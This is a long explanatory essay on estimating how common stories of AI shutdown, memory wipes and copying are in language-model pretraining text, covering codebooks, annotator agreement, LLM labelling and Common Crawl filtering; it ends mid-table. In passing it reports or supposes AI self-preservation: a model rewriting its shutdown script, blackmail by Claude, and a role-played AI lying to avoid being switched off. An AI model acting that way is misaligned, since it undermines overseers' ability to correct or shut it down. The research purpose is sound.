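# Estimating how common AI shutdown and copying stories are in language-model training text

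## What is being counted, and why it matters for language models

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from its pretraining corpus, the text its developers first train it on, much of which comes from the public web. The web contains a lot of fiction about artificial minds, along with related fan fiction, role-play and film discussion. In some of these passages, someone switches the machine off, erases its memory or copies it, all of which can also happen to a language model. Some AI researchers suspect that models pick up habits from such passages, so it is worth knowing how much of a corpus these passages make up.

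### How web text reaches a pretraining corpus

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. Šekrst (2026) puts the scale of training at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens in *Who Put the I in AI?*, a study of where chatbots' statements about themselves come from. The procedure doesn't separate fact from fiction, so it treats a film synopsis and a news report about a failed server the same way.

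Corpora store text as documents, such as a web page, a forum thread or a whole book. Estimates of how common these stories are can change a lot depending on whether they count documents or tokens. Suppose a novel of 120,000 tokens contains a single 600-token scene in which a robot dies. In a document count, the novel and a three-line forum comment about a robot's death each count once. The scene has many times more tokens than the comment, but it makes up only 0.5% of the novel.

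A web page goes through roughly five steps before a model is trained on it. The first is the crawl, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Developers of large models commonly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web. *Is there a safe version of the common crawl*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts its size at 400 terabytes. The archive contains much besides stories. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes it as heavily skewed towards English and American content, with many patents, newspaper articles and promotional pages from sites such as Booking.com and Kickstarter.

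Text extraction then removes the page's code, menus and advertisements, though never completely. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, examined Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens, and still found navigation elements, lists of unrelated items and boilerplate in its documents. This complicates counting stories, because a sidebar headline about a killer robot can turn up on a page about gardening. Deduplication deletes most repeated copies, such as a plot summary that appears word for word on dozens of sites, but keeps retellings in different words.

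Next, a quality filter removes spam and text that the developers consider harmful. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* reports that filtering Common Crawl for pornography and hate speech also removed legitimate pages about same-sex marriage. It also reports that researchers looking for toxic language in a corpus of books used a definition that included anything sexual, threatening or insulting. That definition would cover a computer threatening its crew, so a strict filter could remove more hostile machine stories than friendly ones before anyone starts to count, although whether this happens in practice is unknown.

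In the last step, developers mix the sources and decide how much of each to use. For GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, filtered Common Crawl contained 410 billion tokens and made up 60 percent of the training mixture, but training used only 44 percent of those tokens. OpenAI has released no comparable details for its newer models. Outsiders can count stories only in open corpora, such as Dolma or the older Pile, and have to guess how well the results apply to commercial systems.

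### Three kinds of story

In a shutdown story, an artificial mind is switched off, deleted or retired, or it dies. For example, in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, discovers that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, kills most of the crew, and pleads with the survivor while he removes its memory modules.

In a memory-wipe story, such a mind's memories are erased or reset. Near the end of *Star Wars: Revenge of the Sith* (2005), a senator orders a mind wipe for the droid C-3PO, who gives a short cry of dismay. In a copying story, the mind is duplicated, backed up, restored or run in several instances at once. In *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), the android Data copies his memories into an earlier android of the same make and later dies saving his captain.

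HAL's story has a hostile framing, in which the machine resists, deceives or harms people to avoid or exploit the event. Data's has a benign framing, in which the machine accepts the event, helps with it or is untroubled by it, and nobody is harmed as a result. C-3PO's story fits neither description very well. A single film can also contain both framings. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military network Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down, and at the end a reprogrammed Terminator asks the people it has protected to lower it into molten steel so that nobody can reuse its chip. A fan's post about that film could be a hostile shutdown story, a benign one or both, so the film's title alone is not enough to classify the post.

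All of these belong to AI discourse, a much larger category that includes any text about AI systems, factual or fictional. For example, in 2022 a Google engineer published conversations in which LaMDA, the company's dialogue model, generated statements about a deep fear of being switched off. Press coverage of the episode is AI discourse, but it contains a shutdown story only if it also describes an actual or imagined shutdown.

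### Why a count would bear on model behaviour

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text about misbehaving AIs makes models trained on it misbehave. Its usual source is *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), an essay by Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, who announced it on LessWrong under his forum name. Turner wrote that a powerful model trained to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Some readers objected that a clever model would work out the idea of deception even if its corpus were carefully cleaned. Turner replied that he was concerned that training on statements such as "AI deceives" might strengthen the tendency to deceive, regardless of what the model knew about deception.

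LessWrong's *Alignment Pretraining* page adds that depictions of AI in the training text act as a prior distribution, a starting set of expectations about what kind of character an AI is. When later training turns the model into an assistant, the familiar characters are the easiest for it to adopt.

If stories about AI shutdown, memory wipes and copying make up only a tiny share of a corpus, or if benign versions far outnumber hostile ones, then sheer repetition of the hostile plot is a poor explanation for why a model resists shutdown. A developer who wants to remove such text, or outweigh it with friendlier text, also needs to know how much of it there is.

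Arguments about the hypothesis often conflate three questions: how common the stories are, which framing dominates, and whether frequency changes a model's behaviour. Answering one doesn't answer the others. A corpus might hold millions of these stories, nearly all of them benign. Hostile stories might dominate and have no measurable effect, or a few hundred vivid passages might have a large one. Counting can answer the first two questions, but only experiments on models can answer the third. The evidence on behaviour includes the AI company Anthropic's account of blackmail by its model Claude and a training experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026).

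*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a sceptical reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shows this confusion. It argues that one more story is a drop in the ocean, because there are already thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones, and millions about good and bad people. This is a persuasive defence of writing one more story, but it has little force against the hypothesis itself, which concerns the combined effect of all the stories that already exist. Both "thousands" are also guesses, and no count supports the even balance of good and bad that they suggest.

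Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Turner himself has called the effect "pretty hypothetical". TurnTrout's post cites an analysis using influence functions, which estimate which training passages contributed most to a given output. For an output in which an AI prefers to stay operational, the most influential passage was a script featuring HAL 9000. In a comment under the post, Bronson Schoen pointed out that the second most influential passage was about an exhausted man facing a snake and expecting to die. If ordinary human survival scenes also teach self-preservation, even a perfect count of stories about machines would leave out some of the relevant text.

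### What researchers have counted so far

A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no count of shutdown, memory-wipe or copying stories in any corpus. A paper on another subject may still include one in an appendix. The *Alignment Pretraining* page on LessWrong lists nearly thirty posts, the latest from the same month, on filtering, synthetic training text and model personas. None of the titles suggests that the post contains a count.

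The nearest published figures come from Šekrst, who used an index of exact string counts to look up 44 phrases, including capitalised variants, in the Pile and Dolma. "As an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. Phrases that report a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded", occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma, or about once per two billion tokens of Dolma. These counts miss stories that use other wordings, such as "HAL said" or "the robot replied". None of the 44 phrases concerns shutdown, memory wipes or copying. Šekrst asked the models whether they were afraid of being shut down, but did not search the corpora for that question.

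Johnson and colleagues scored about 13 million short passages from Dolma on twelve narrative features, including conflict, the density of events, and focalization, which is the degree to which a passage presents events through a character's eyes. None of the features measures whether the character is a machine. They deliberately weighted the sample towards stories, drawing three quarters of it from passages that a classifier had already rated as probably narrative, so they warn that its proportions do not apply to Dolma as a whole. Even in this sample, the features that depend on a character averaged close to the bottom of a five-point scale, so most of the text is not told from any mind's point of view.

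The broadest figure comes from Tice and colleagues, who ran a two-stage blocklist over 500 billion tokens of web text to build a corpus with little AI discourse. One stage looked for general discussion of AI, and the other for intelligent non-human entities, such as HAL 9000, mentioned with negative sentiment. The blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the data, or about 46.5 billion tokens. This figure covers AI discourse in a very wide sense and does not separate fiction from fact or identify shutdown and copying stories. It also cannot show whether negative or positive portrayals are more common, because the second stage searched for negative ones and no stage searched for positive ones.

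Another type of evidence comes from testing what a model has memorised. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) describes fill-in-the-blank tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on fiction about humans who create artificial beings. The models had memorised every film and series script in the test, but not all of the literary works available online. The study also names fan fiction forums and video game discussions as possible sources of the models' ideas about artificial beings. Memorisation is good evidence that a text was in the corpus, but it doesn't show what share of the corpus such texts make up, and the study gives no figures for fan fiction.

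### Prevalence, recall, precision and specificity

No one can read a trillion tokens, so any count has to rely on a search or a classifier to flag likely documents, and it will miss some relevant documents and flag some irrelevant ones. The table illustrates four measures that describe such a count, using invented numbers for a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 documents.

| | Shutdown story | Not a shutdown story | Total |
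|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the search | 160 | 998 | 1,158 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 98,802 | 98,842 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of documents in the corpus that belong to the category, here 200 of 100,000, or 0.2 percent. Recall is the share of true cases that the search flags, 160 of 200, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are true cases, 160 of 1,158, or about 14 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the search does not flag, 98,802 of 99,800, or 99 percent.

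In the invented table, shutdown stories make up 0.2 percent of documents. If we used a search with 80 percent recall and 99 percent specificity and took the share it flagged as the prevalence, we would report 1.16 percent, almost six times the true figure. Because nearly every document is a non-case, a 1 percent error rate produces far more false alarms than there are stories to find. The problem can be worse with a tool built for another purpose, such as the blocklist of Tice and colleagues, which flags 9.3 percent of their corpus. If shutdown stories made up 0.2 percent of that corpus too, the blocklist's precision for them would be about 2 percent, even if it caught every one.

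Precision is the easiest of these measures to check, because it only requires reading what the search flagged. Šekrst reports an example that uses model outputs rather than a corpus. A hand check of 452 outputs flagged as references to AI found 19 false positives, a precision of about 96 percent. Almost all the errors involved the word "model" in some other sense. This kind of check doesn't measure how many true cases the search missed. To estimate recall or prevalence, people also have to read documents the search didn't flag, and they have to agree on what makes a passage a shutdown story.

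## Writing labelling rules and checking the labellers

Before these stories can be counted, labellers need a codebook, a written set of rules for deciding what counts and how to describe it. There seems to be no published codebook for stories about machine shutdown, memory wipes or copying. *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?* (Antoniak, Mire and colleagues, 2023) provides the best starting point, a codebook for finding stories in Reddit posts and comments.

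They define a story as a sequence of at least two specific, connected events involving one or more people. Animals and aliens count as people, so a robot can too. Their rule that "References to stories aren't stories" is especially useful here because film fans often mention HAL 9000 without retelling anything that happens to it.

The closest precedent for labelling text about AI is less helpful. To test their blocklist, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand as unrelated to AI, neutral, about misaligned AI or, rarely, about well-behaved AI. The misaligned label, given to 230 documents, covers any intelligent non-human entity in conflict with humans. A technical essay on deceptive AI and a story about a murderous robot therefore get the same label, which doesn't record whether anyone switches a machine off.

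### A codebook with five fields

To find out how common the stories are and how they portray the machine, labellers can record five things about each passage.

| Field | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Span | First and last token | Take in everything a reader needs to summarise the event and its outcome. |
| Event | Shutdown, memory wipe, copying | Pick every event that happens to an artificial mind, or that someone attempts or threatens. |
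| Telling | Narrated, summarised, argued about, mentioned | Pick the fullest form that the span contains. |
| Fiction | Yes, no, unclear | Judge from the document, and ignore how plausible the events are. |
| Framing | Hostile, benign, tragic, mixed, none | Judge from what the machine does and what happens to people. |

An artificial mind, for this purpose, is anything manufactured that the text presents as thinking, wanting or speaking for itself.

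Marking spans is slower than labelling whole documents, but it lets a researcher work out both a document count and a token count, while document labels give only the first. The two counts can differ a lot even in short texts. Antoniak and colleagues used texts of 100 to 500 tokens, and the stories they found averaged 119 tokens in posts and 92 in comments.

The "telling" field draws on the distinction in literary theory between the fabula, which is the chronological sequence of events, and the discourse, which is the way a text presents them (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*). A film scene and its synopsis can share a fabula, so narrated and summarised passages both count as stories. Passages that only argue about shutdown, such as an essay on whether it is wrong to delete a chatbot, or only mention an artificial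 mind, such as a joke comparing a printer to HAL, belong to AI discourse. Researchers should total these separately. Scenes are also worth separating from synopses because they usually include the machine's own words, though nobody knows whether that affects what a language model learns.

The tragic framing covers stories in which the machine is the victim, which the hostile and benign framings leave out. The machine suffers or doesn't want the event, but uses neither force nor deceit to prevent it. C-3PO's mind wipe, at which he gives a short cry of dismay, is an example. "Mixed" is for spans in which different machines or events have different framings, such as a synopsis of *Terminator 2* that covers both Skynet's war and the Terminator's request to die. "None" is for passages that give no sign of how the machine responds, such as "the museum retired its robot guide in May".

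### Hard cases

A search for "shut down the computer" will mostly find instructions about ordinary machines. These don't count as cases because the text doesn't present the computer as a mind. "My laptop died and took my thesis with it" doesn't count either, because the laptop is still an ordinary machine even though the sentence describes it as dying. "Shut down the computer" would count in a scene where the computer replies.

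A cloned human doesn't count as a case, and neither does a human with amnesia, even in a thriller where a spy agency has "wiped" his memory. Science fiction also has borderline cases, such as a scanned human mind that runs as software. A codebook could reasonably include or exclude these, but it is safer to include them with a flag for human origin, because a researcher who disagrees can then remove them without relabelling anything.

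A plot summary of *2001* that covers both HAL's murders and its disconnection counts as summarised fiction with a shutdown and a hostile framing. A television listing that reads "a computer turns on its crew" is not a case, because it contains no shutdown. Labellers should use the whole document and ignore anything they remember about the film. A fan page that transcribes only HAL's pleading therefore gets a tragic label, even though the full script gets a hostile one. This is slightly odd, but a model trained on that page alone wouldn't learn about the murders from it.

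News reports about real models need the same care. Suppose a journalist describes an experiment in which researchers told a language model that they would shut it down, and the model rewrote the shutdown script. This is a non-fiction shutdown story, and its framing is hostile because the model resisted, even though nobody was in danger. A report that gives only the percentage of trials in which models resisted doesn't describe a particular event, so it goes under "argued about". Researchers should keep the factual stories, because the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis covers any text about misbehaving AIs.

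The last case is a turn on a role-play forum in which a user, playing an AI, begs another character not to switch it off. No shutdown has happened yet. Antoniak and colleagues accept hypothetical and future events only when the passage is strongly story-like. Labellers could reasonably adapt this rule by counting a threatened shutdown once a character has announced it or begun to carry it out, and excluding passages in which an AI only wonders what being switched off might feel like. Begging involves neither force nor deceit, so the framing is tragic. If the AI lies by claiming that a hospital's ventilators will stop if it is switched off, the framing is hostile. A single turn rarely shows how the scene ends, so labellers should read the whole exchange.

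### Why 90 percent agreement can mean little

Even with good rules, people will label some passages differently. The usual check is to have two people label the same passages independently and compare the results. Suppose they label 200 passages for whether each contains a shutdown story. Both answer yes for 20 passages and no for 160. They disagree on the other 20, where the first person answers yes for 10 and the second answers yes for the other 10.

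They agree on 180 of 200 passages, or 90 percent. But some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each of them answers yes for 30 passages, or 15 percent. If they had picked those passages at random, both would answer yes 2.25 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and no 72.25 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so they would agree on 74.5 percent of passages. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

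kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Researchers often describe the values in between using bands proposed by Landis and Koch, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) lists as fair from 0.21, moderate from 0.41, substantial from 0.61 and almost perfect from 0.81. These labellers only just reach "substantial". With 200 passages, the margin of error puts kappa between roughly 0.45 and 0.77, so their agreement could be only moderate.

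Raw agreement becomes more misleading as the category gets rarer. The table compares this sample with a second invented one. In the second sample, the labellers again disagree on 20 passages, with each marking 10 as stories that the other does not, but they agree on only two stories.

| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 20 | 2 |
| Both no | 160 | 178 |
| Disagree | 20 | 20 |
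| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Positive agreement | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Negative agreement | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Positive agreement is the share of both labellers' yes answers that the other labeller matched. In the second sample it is 4 out of 24, so the labellers barely agree on what a shutdown story is. The 178 easy negatives hide this. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) illustrates the problem with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People may disagree about which animal it shows, but they all agree that it shows no other animal, so adding irrelevant animals to the list of labels raises agreement without making anyone more reliable.

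Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is suitable when one answer dominates. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 95 percent of labels, but kappa was only moderate. The researchers treated this as a known paradox of kappa and relied more on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays high when one answer dominates. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes Gwet's objection that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every rating as if the labeller had assigned it at random. It also gives the reply from Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to achieve when nearly all the cases are alike.

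Kraemer's position is more convincing for rare stories. AC1 rises slightly between the two samples, even though agreement on the actual stories falls sharply. Two people who each flagged 6 percent of passages at random would get an AC1 of about 0.87. A count of shutdown stories should be reported with positive agreement, kappa and the four raw numbers, so that readers can calculate other measures.

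If 0.2 percent of documents contained a shutdown story, 200 random documents would usually contain none. The agreement sample therefore has to include extra passages that a search has flagged as likely shutdown stories. These are harder to label than a random draw. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) gives the same warning about its own samples. In that study, two coders reached substantial agreement on the narrative frame of a comment but only moderate agreement on its sentiment and stance. This is a reason to base the framing label on what the machine does rather than on the passage's tone.

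Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. Antoniak and colleagues report a kappa of 0.66 for whether a text contains a story and 0.72 for the story spans, but their two labellers had helped write the codebook and often discussed difficult examples. *ARGUS* (2026) gave seven annotators the same definitions and a brief training session, then asked them to label whole comments. Agreement was only fair, but it rose to 0.50 and 0.61 within groups of annotators who interpreted stories similarly, which suggests that some people are consistently stricter than others. Strict and lenient labellers would produce different estimates of prevalence from the same text, so a study should also publish how often each person answered yes.

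### A template from 13 million passages

Johnson and colleagues have already used a codebook to label a few hundred passages by hand and millions automatically. A pair of small classifiers called NarraBERT produced the automatically labelled dataset, NarraDolma.

Their codebook has 11 dimensions. Five concern characters: focalization, emotion, cognition, change of state and conflict. Four concern the setting: concreteness, sensory detail, and how firmly the passage places the reader in a time and, separately, in a place. Annotators rated these nine from 1 to 5. For the other two, they decided which of two neighbouring events came first and whether one caused or enabled the other. The dataset's twelfth feature, event density, comes from software that detects events.

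The team drew about 51 million three-sentence passages from 15 million Dolma documents. They scored each passage for how likely it was to be narrative and sorted the documents by subject with WebOrganizer, a tool that labels web pages by topic and format. They then selected 400 passages from this pool to label by hand, 85 percent of them with a narrative score above one half. One author labelled all 400, and two other people labelled a portion to check agreement. Calibrating the annotators took several months.

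Next, they split the hand-labelled ratings into two sets of 200. They used the first to compare three large language models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 4 31B. None was best on every dimension, so they chose Gemma, which was cheap and good enough, and had it label 25,000 passages. They then trained NarraBERT to reproduce Gemma's labels, a technique called distillation. NarraBERT consists of two RoBERTa models with roughly 125 million parameters each, compared with Gemma's 31 billion, so it could label about 13 million passages at low cost. They tested NarraBERT against the second set of 200 ratings.

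The table shows average agreement at each stage. Krippendorff's alpha works like kappa but treats ratings of 2 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Characters (alpha) | Setting (alpha) | Event order and cause (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators with each other | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Gemma with human labels | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
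| NarraBERT with human labels | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Agreement on the character ratings fell only slightly between the human labellers and the small classifier. Agreement on event relations fell much more, mainly when the language model replaced the human labellers. The later event test is also not fully independent, because there were too few event pairs to split into two sets. The character dimension most relevant to shutdown stories is probably change of state, which includes changes to a character's existence. Human agreement on it was 0.69, the lowest of the five character dimensions, and agreement fell to 0.62 with NarraBERT.

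Scores differ widely between sources. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books, score high on focalization and conflict and lower on placing the reader in time, while Wikipedia shows the opposite pattern. By topic, history scores high on time and low on focalization, and social life and literature show the reverse. Crime and law texts contain plenty of conflict, but little of it is told from a character's point of view. Among formats, creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections score high on focalization. Tutorials are concrete but score low on most other features.

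Documents also vary widely within each source. On a scale where 1 means as varied as the whole dataset, the average source scores 0.96. Wikipedia is more uniform, at 0.68, but Reddit scores 1.09 and creative writing 1.01. A developer who added more Reddit would get an uneven mix of narrative text. The profiles also suggest that a general narrative score would be a poor way to find shutdown stories, because Wikipedia's low focalization probably extends to its plot summaries, where many film shutdowns appear.

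Johnson and colleagues consider these relative patterns informative, but their sample favours narrative text, so even a perfect count of shutdown stories in NarraDolma would not give the share of such stories in raw Dolma.

### What carries over to shutdown and copying stories

The overall procedure carries over well. A researcher can label a sample by hand, use half of it to choose a language model, have that model label a larger sample, train a small classifier on the model's labels, and test the classifier on the other half of the hand-labelled sample. Reporting agreement at every stage shows where errors enter. But 400 hand-labelled passages wouldn't be enough here, because a sample of that size would probably contain very few shutdown stories, or none. Averaging passage scores over a document wouldn't work either, because one robot's death would barely change the average for a long novel.

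The most serious problem is that the passages can be too short to show how a story frames a shutdown. Consider three invented sentences: "The engineer reached for the switch. 'I understand,' said the ship. One by one, its lights went out." This looks like a benign shutdown. If the next sentence reveals that the ship had already sealed the crew in the airlock, the framing is hostile, but a labeller given only three sentences would not know that. A short passage can also include a threat but leave out the peaceful ending that follows. More labellers or a better model would not help, because the information they need isn't in the passage.

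Short passages also make it harder to recognise a story. Only 35 percent of the passages in NarraDolma's training sample contained two or more detected events, the minimum for a story under the rules of Antoniak and colleagues. The study also excluded hypothetical, negated and future events, so its method would miss many scenes in which someone threatens to shut a machine down, or tries and fails.

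It is better to start from the event and extend the passage in both directions until it includes the outcome or reaches the end of the document. If the document ends first, the labeller can choose a sixth framing value, "outcome not shown", instead of guessing. People seem able to find endings fairly reliably. In *M-SENSE* (2023), annotators marking up personal stories from Reddit agreed more often on the resolution (81 percent) than on the climax (74 percent).

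Long passages are harder to handle with distillation, though. RoBERTa models accept at most 512 tokens, and Johnson and colleagues trained theirs with a limit of 200, while a detailed film synopsis can be much longer than either. One solution is to have a small classifier detect the event, then give only the flagged passages, at full length, to a larger model that judges the framing. Using a short summary of the document would be riskier. Johnson and colleagues showed their human annotators a machine-written summary based on three excerpts, from the start, middle and end of the page. Such a summary can show what kind of page a passage comes from, but the outcome of a shutdown could easily fall between the excerpts.

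The hand-labelled sample also needs to cover every kind of text in the count. When Antoniak and colleagues trained a story classifier on their Reddit data, it reached an F1 of 0.81 on other Reddit texts. The same kind of classifier trained mostly on book passages reached only 0.65 on Reddit. A classifier trained on published science fiction could do similarly badly on role-play forums.

### Checking a language model's labels

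Language models can label text far faster than people, but they don't always follow the codebook. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a model may label text by the everyday meaning of a category instead of the definition in the instructions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested this by giving models definitions that conflicted with the original labels in three codebooks for political text. The models rarely followed the new definitions, and further training on labelled examples made them more likely to stick to the original ones.

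This is a danger for framing labels. A model asked whether a story is "hostile" may respond to a gloomy tone or a villainous robot, whether or not the machine resists anything. Factual questions would be safer: did the machine resist, deceive or harm anyone in connection with the event, did it accept or help, did it show distress, and did anyone get hurt? A fixed rule can then turn the answers into a framing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends giving concrete examples for every point on a scale and stating in advance whether the model has to quote evidence from the text. Quotations would be worth requiring for framing labels, because a person could then quickly check that the event the model describes is in the story.

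Some errors will come from the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that if the written rule is unclear, changing the prompt may bring the model closer to the existing labels without improving the measurement. The remedy is to look at repeated errors and ask whether the rule needs rewriting. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes running several models and having experts look at the passages on which they disagree. For shutdown stories, these would probably include many passages about scanned human minds and many unfinished role-play scenes. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so people should also check some of the passages on which the models agree.

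These revisions to the prompt have to be finished before the real test begins. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) rules out using the validation data to improve the prompt, because this can make precision look better than it is. A keyword list also has to be tested on documents that weren't used to build it. Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to catch all 230 of their labelled misalignment documents, so its success on those documents is not an independent estimate of recall.

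Even a well-tested labeller can lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, mostly about differences between groups of texts. The strongest models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real difference. The rate was 5 percent for detecting humour but over 65 percent for classifying ideology and frames with some models and prompts. High agreement between human annotators did not predict fewer wrong conclusions.

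Newer models are probably better labellers, since the study found that the risk falls as models improve. Still, "hostile shutdowns are more common in fan fiction than in film discussion" is the same kind of claim as those that went wrong in the study. Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels alone produced fewer false discoveries than human labels combined with 100,000 uncorrected machine labels. But a small human sample will miss many real differences and may contain hardly any stories this rare. A useful count therefore needs machine labels to find the stories and a separate set of human labels to measure the machine's errors.

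Distillation then passes the language model's mistakes on to the small classifier. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, measured the effect on 14 classification tasks. For each task, they checked GPT-4 against 250 human-labelled texts and had it label 1,000 more. They then trained small classifiers on those labels and tested them on another 1,000 human-labelled texts. These classifiers came close to ones trained on human labels, with a median difference in F1 of 0.039.

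Although the F1 scores are similar, the classifiers would give very different counts. The small model BERT had a median precision of 0.71 and recall of 0.54 when trained on human labels, and 0.50 and 0.74 when trained on GPT-4's labels. A classifier's count divided by the true count equals its recall divided by its precision. On a task with exactly these median scores, the first classifier would therefore report about 24 percent too few cases and the second about 48 percent too many. The excess would be much larger for a category as rare as shutdown stories, because false alarms would come from a far bigger pool of irrelevant text. Researchers therefore have to correct the raw count for labelling error before they report it.

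## Choosing the corpus and weighing its sources

Even a corrected count applies only to the text it came from. The same classifier would give different figures for a raw web crawl, a cleaned version of that crawl, and the mix of sources a developer used to train a model.

Raw Common Crawl shows how common shutdown stories are on the crawlable public web. Cleaned sets such as DCLM and FineWeb, which each take trillions of tokens from Common Crawl, show how common the stories are in text that developers can download and use. A model's training mixture is the most relevant source for self-fulfilling misalignment, because only the mixture shows how much shutdown-story text that model was trained on.

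A source's share of the collected text can differ greatly from its share of the training mixture. Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reports that Common Crawl made up more than 80 percent of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3 but only 60 percent of the training mixture. OpenAI gave smaller and cleaner sources extra weight in training. Wikipedia, for example, made up less than 1 percent of the collection but 3 percent of the mixture.

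### What Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl's staff told Baack that it covers only a very small part of the web, although people often call it a copy of the internet. Common Crawl says its archive holds 10 petabytes and over 250 billion pages, and it adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month. The 400-terabyte figure from LessWrong probably describes a single month. Each month's crawl is a separate dataset, and developers choose which ones to combine.

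Since 2017, the crawler has chosen pages mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily someone could reach a site by following links from other sites. In its standard form, the score of a site x is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links between another site y and x, and the sum runs over all the other sites. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, and a site two links away adds 1/2. The higher the score, the more likely the crawler is to visit x and the more of its pages it saves.

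Common Crawl's scoring favours well-known sites, so a small role-play forum that few other sites link to would score low. The crawler takes only a sample of even the well-known sites, so Common Crawl contains some Wikipedia articles but not all of them. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a monthly crawl stops at around three billion pages because a larger one would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk. Those lower-ranked pages probably include some hobby forums.

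Website owners can also keep the crawler out with robots.txt, a public file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but Common Crawl does. Facebook and other large social networks have blocked Common Crawl for years, and publishers such as the *New York Times* now block it too. Some sites use commercial bot defences instead, and Common Crawl reports that these sometimes treat its crawler like an AI company's bot.

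The dates of the crawls affect the count. A site that blocks the crawler disappears from later crawls but stays in earlier ones. Newer crawls probably also contain more news reports about real chatbots and shutdown experiments. About half the pages in each monthly crawl also appeared in an earlier one, so a corpus that combines ten months can contain the same popular film synopsis ten times.

### How cleaning changes the share of fiction

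Deduplication removes many of these repeats. Suppose 40 websites carry the same synopsis of *2001*, while a fan's story about HAL appears on one site. The synopsis counts 40 times in the raw crawl and once after deduplication, so the fan's story makes up a larger share of the remaining text. A count from raw Common Crawl would therefore overstate how much widely copied text goes into training.

Simple filters can have a larger effect on fiction. C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl, leaves out every page that contains a word on a public list of obscene terms. One such word can remove a novel-length story, including a robot's death in an unrelated scene. Another common rule keeps only lines that end with a punctuation mark. In a film script, this would delete the scene headings and the characters' names but keep most of the dialogue, so a labeller might not be able to tell which lines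 the machine speaks.

Other filters use a classifier to find text that resembles a trusted sample. For Pile-CC, the part of the Pile that comes from Common Crawl, the trusted sample was web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Such a filter might treat a film review very differently from a chapter of fan fiction, but the effect is hard to predict without measuring it.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful measurements in *Organize the Web*. They used simple filters and deduplication to reduce 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to 200 billion. They then used WebOrganizer to label each remaining page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is the page's subject, such as health, games or religion, and the format is the kind of page, such as a tutorial, a news article or a comment section. A fan's forum post about *Terminator 2* would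 have the topic "entertainment" and the format "comment section".

To build WebOrganizer, the researchers wrote definitions of the categories, had a large language model apply them to sample pages, and revised them where the results were unclear. They then trained small classifiers to reproduce the large model's labels. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers matched it 93.5 percent of the time for topics and 91.8 percent for formats. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with people, so the results for small categories could be fairly inaccurate.

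They also applied two quality filters separately, each keeping the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value. The DCLM filter scores text by how closely it resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The table gives the share of the corpus in each relevant category before and after filtering.

| Category | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
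|---|---|---|---|
| *Formats* | | | |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Comment section or forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
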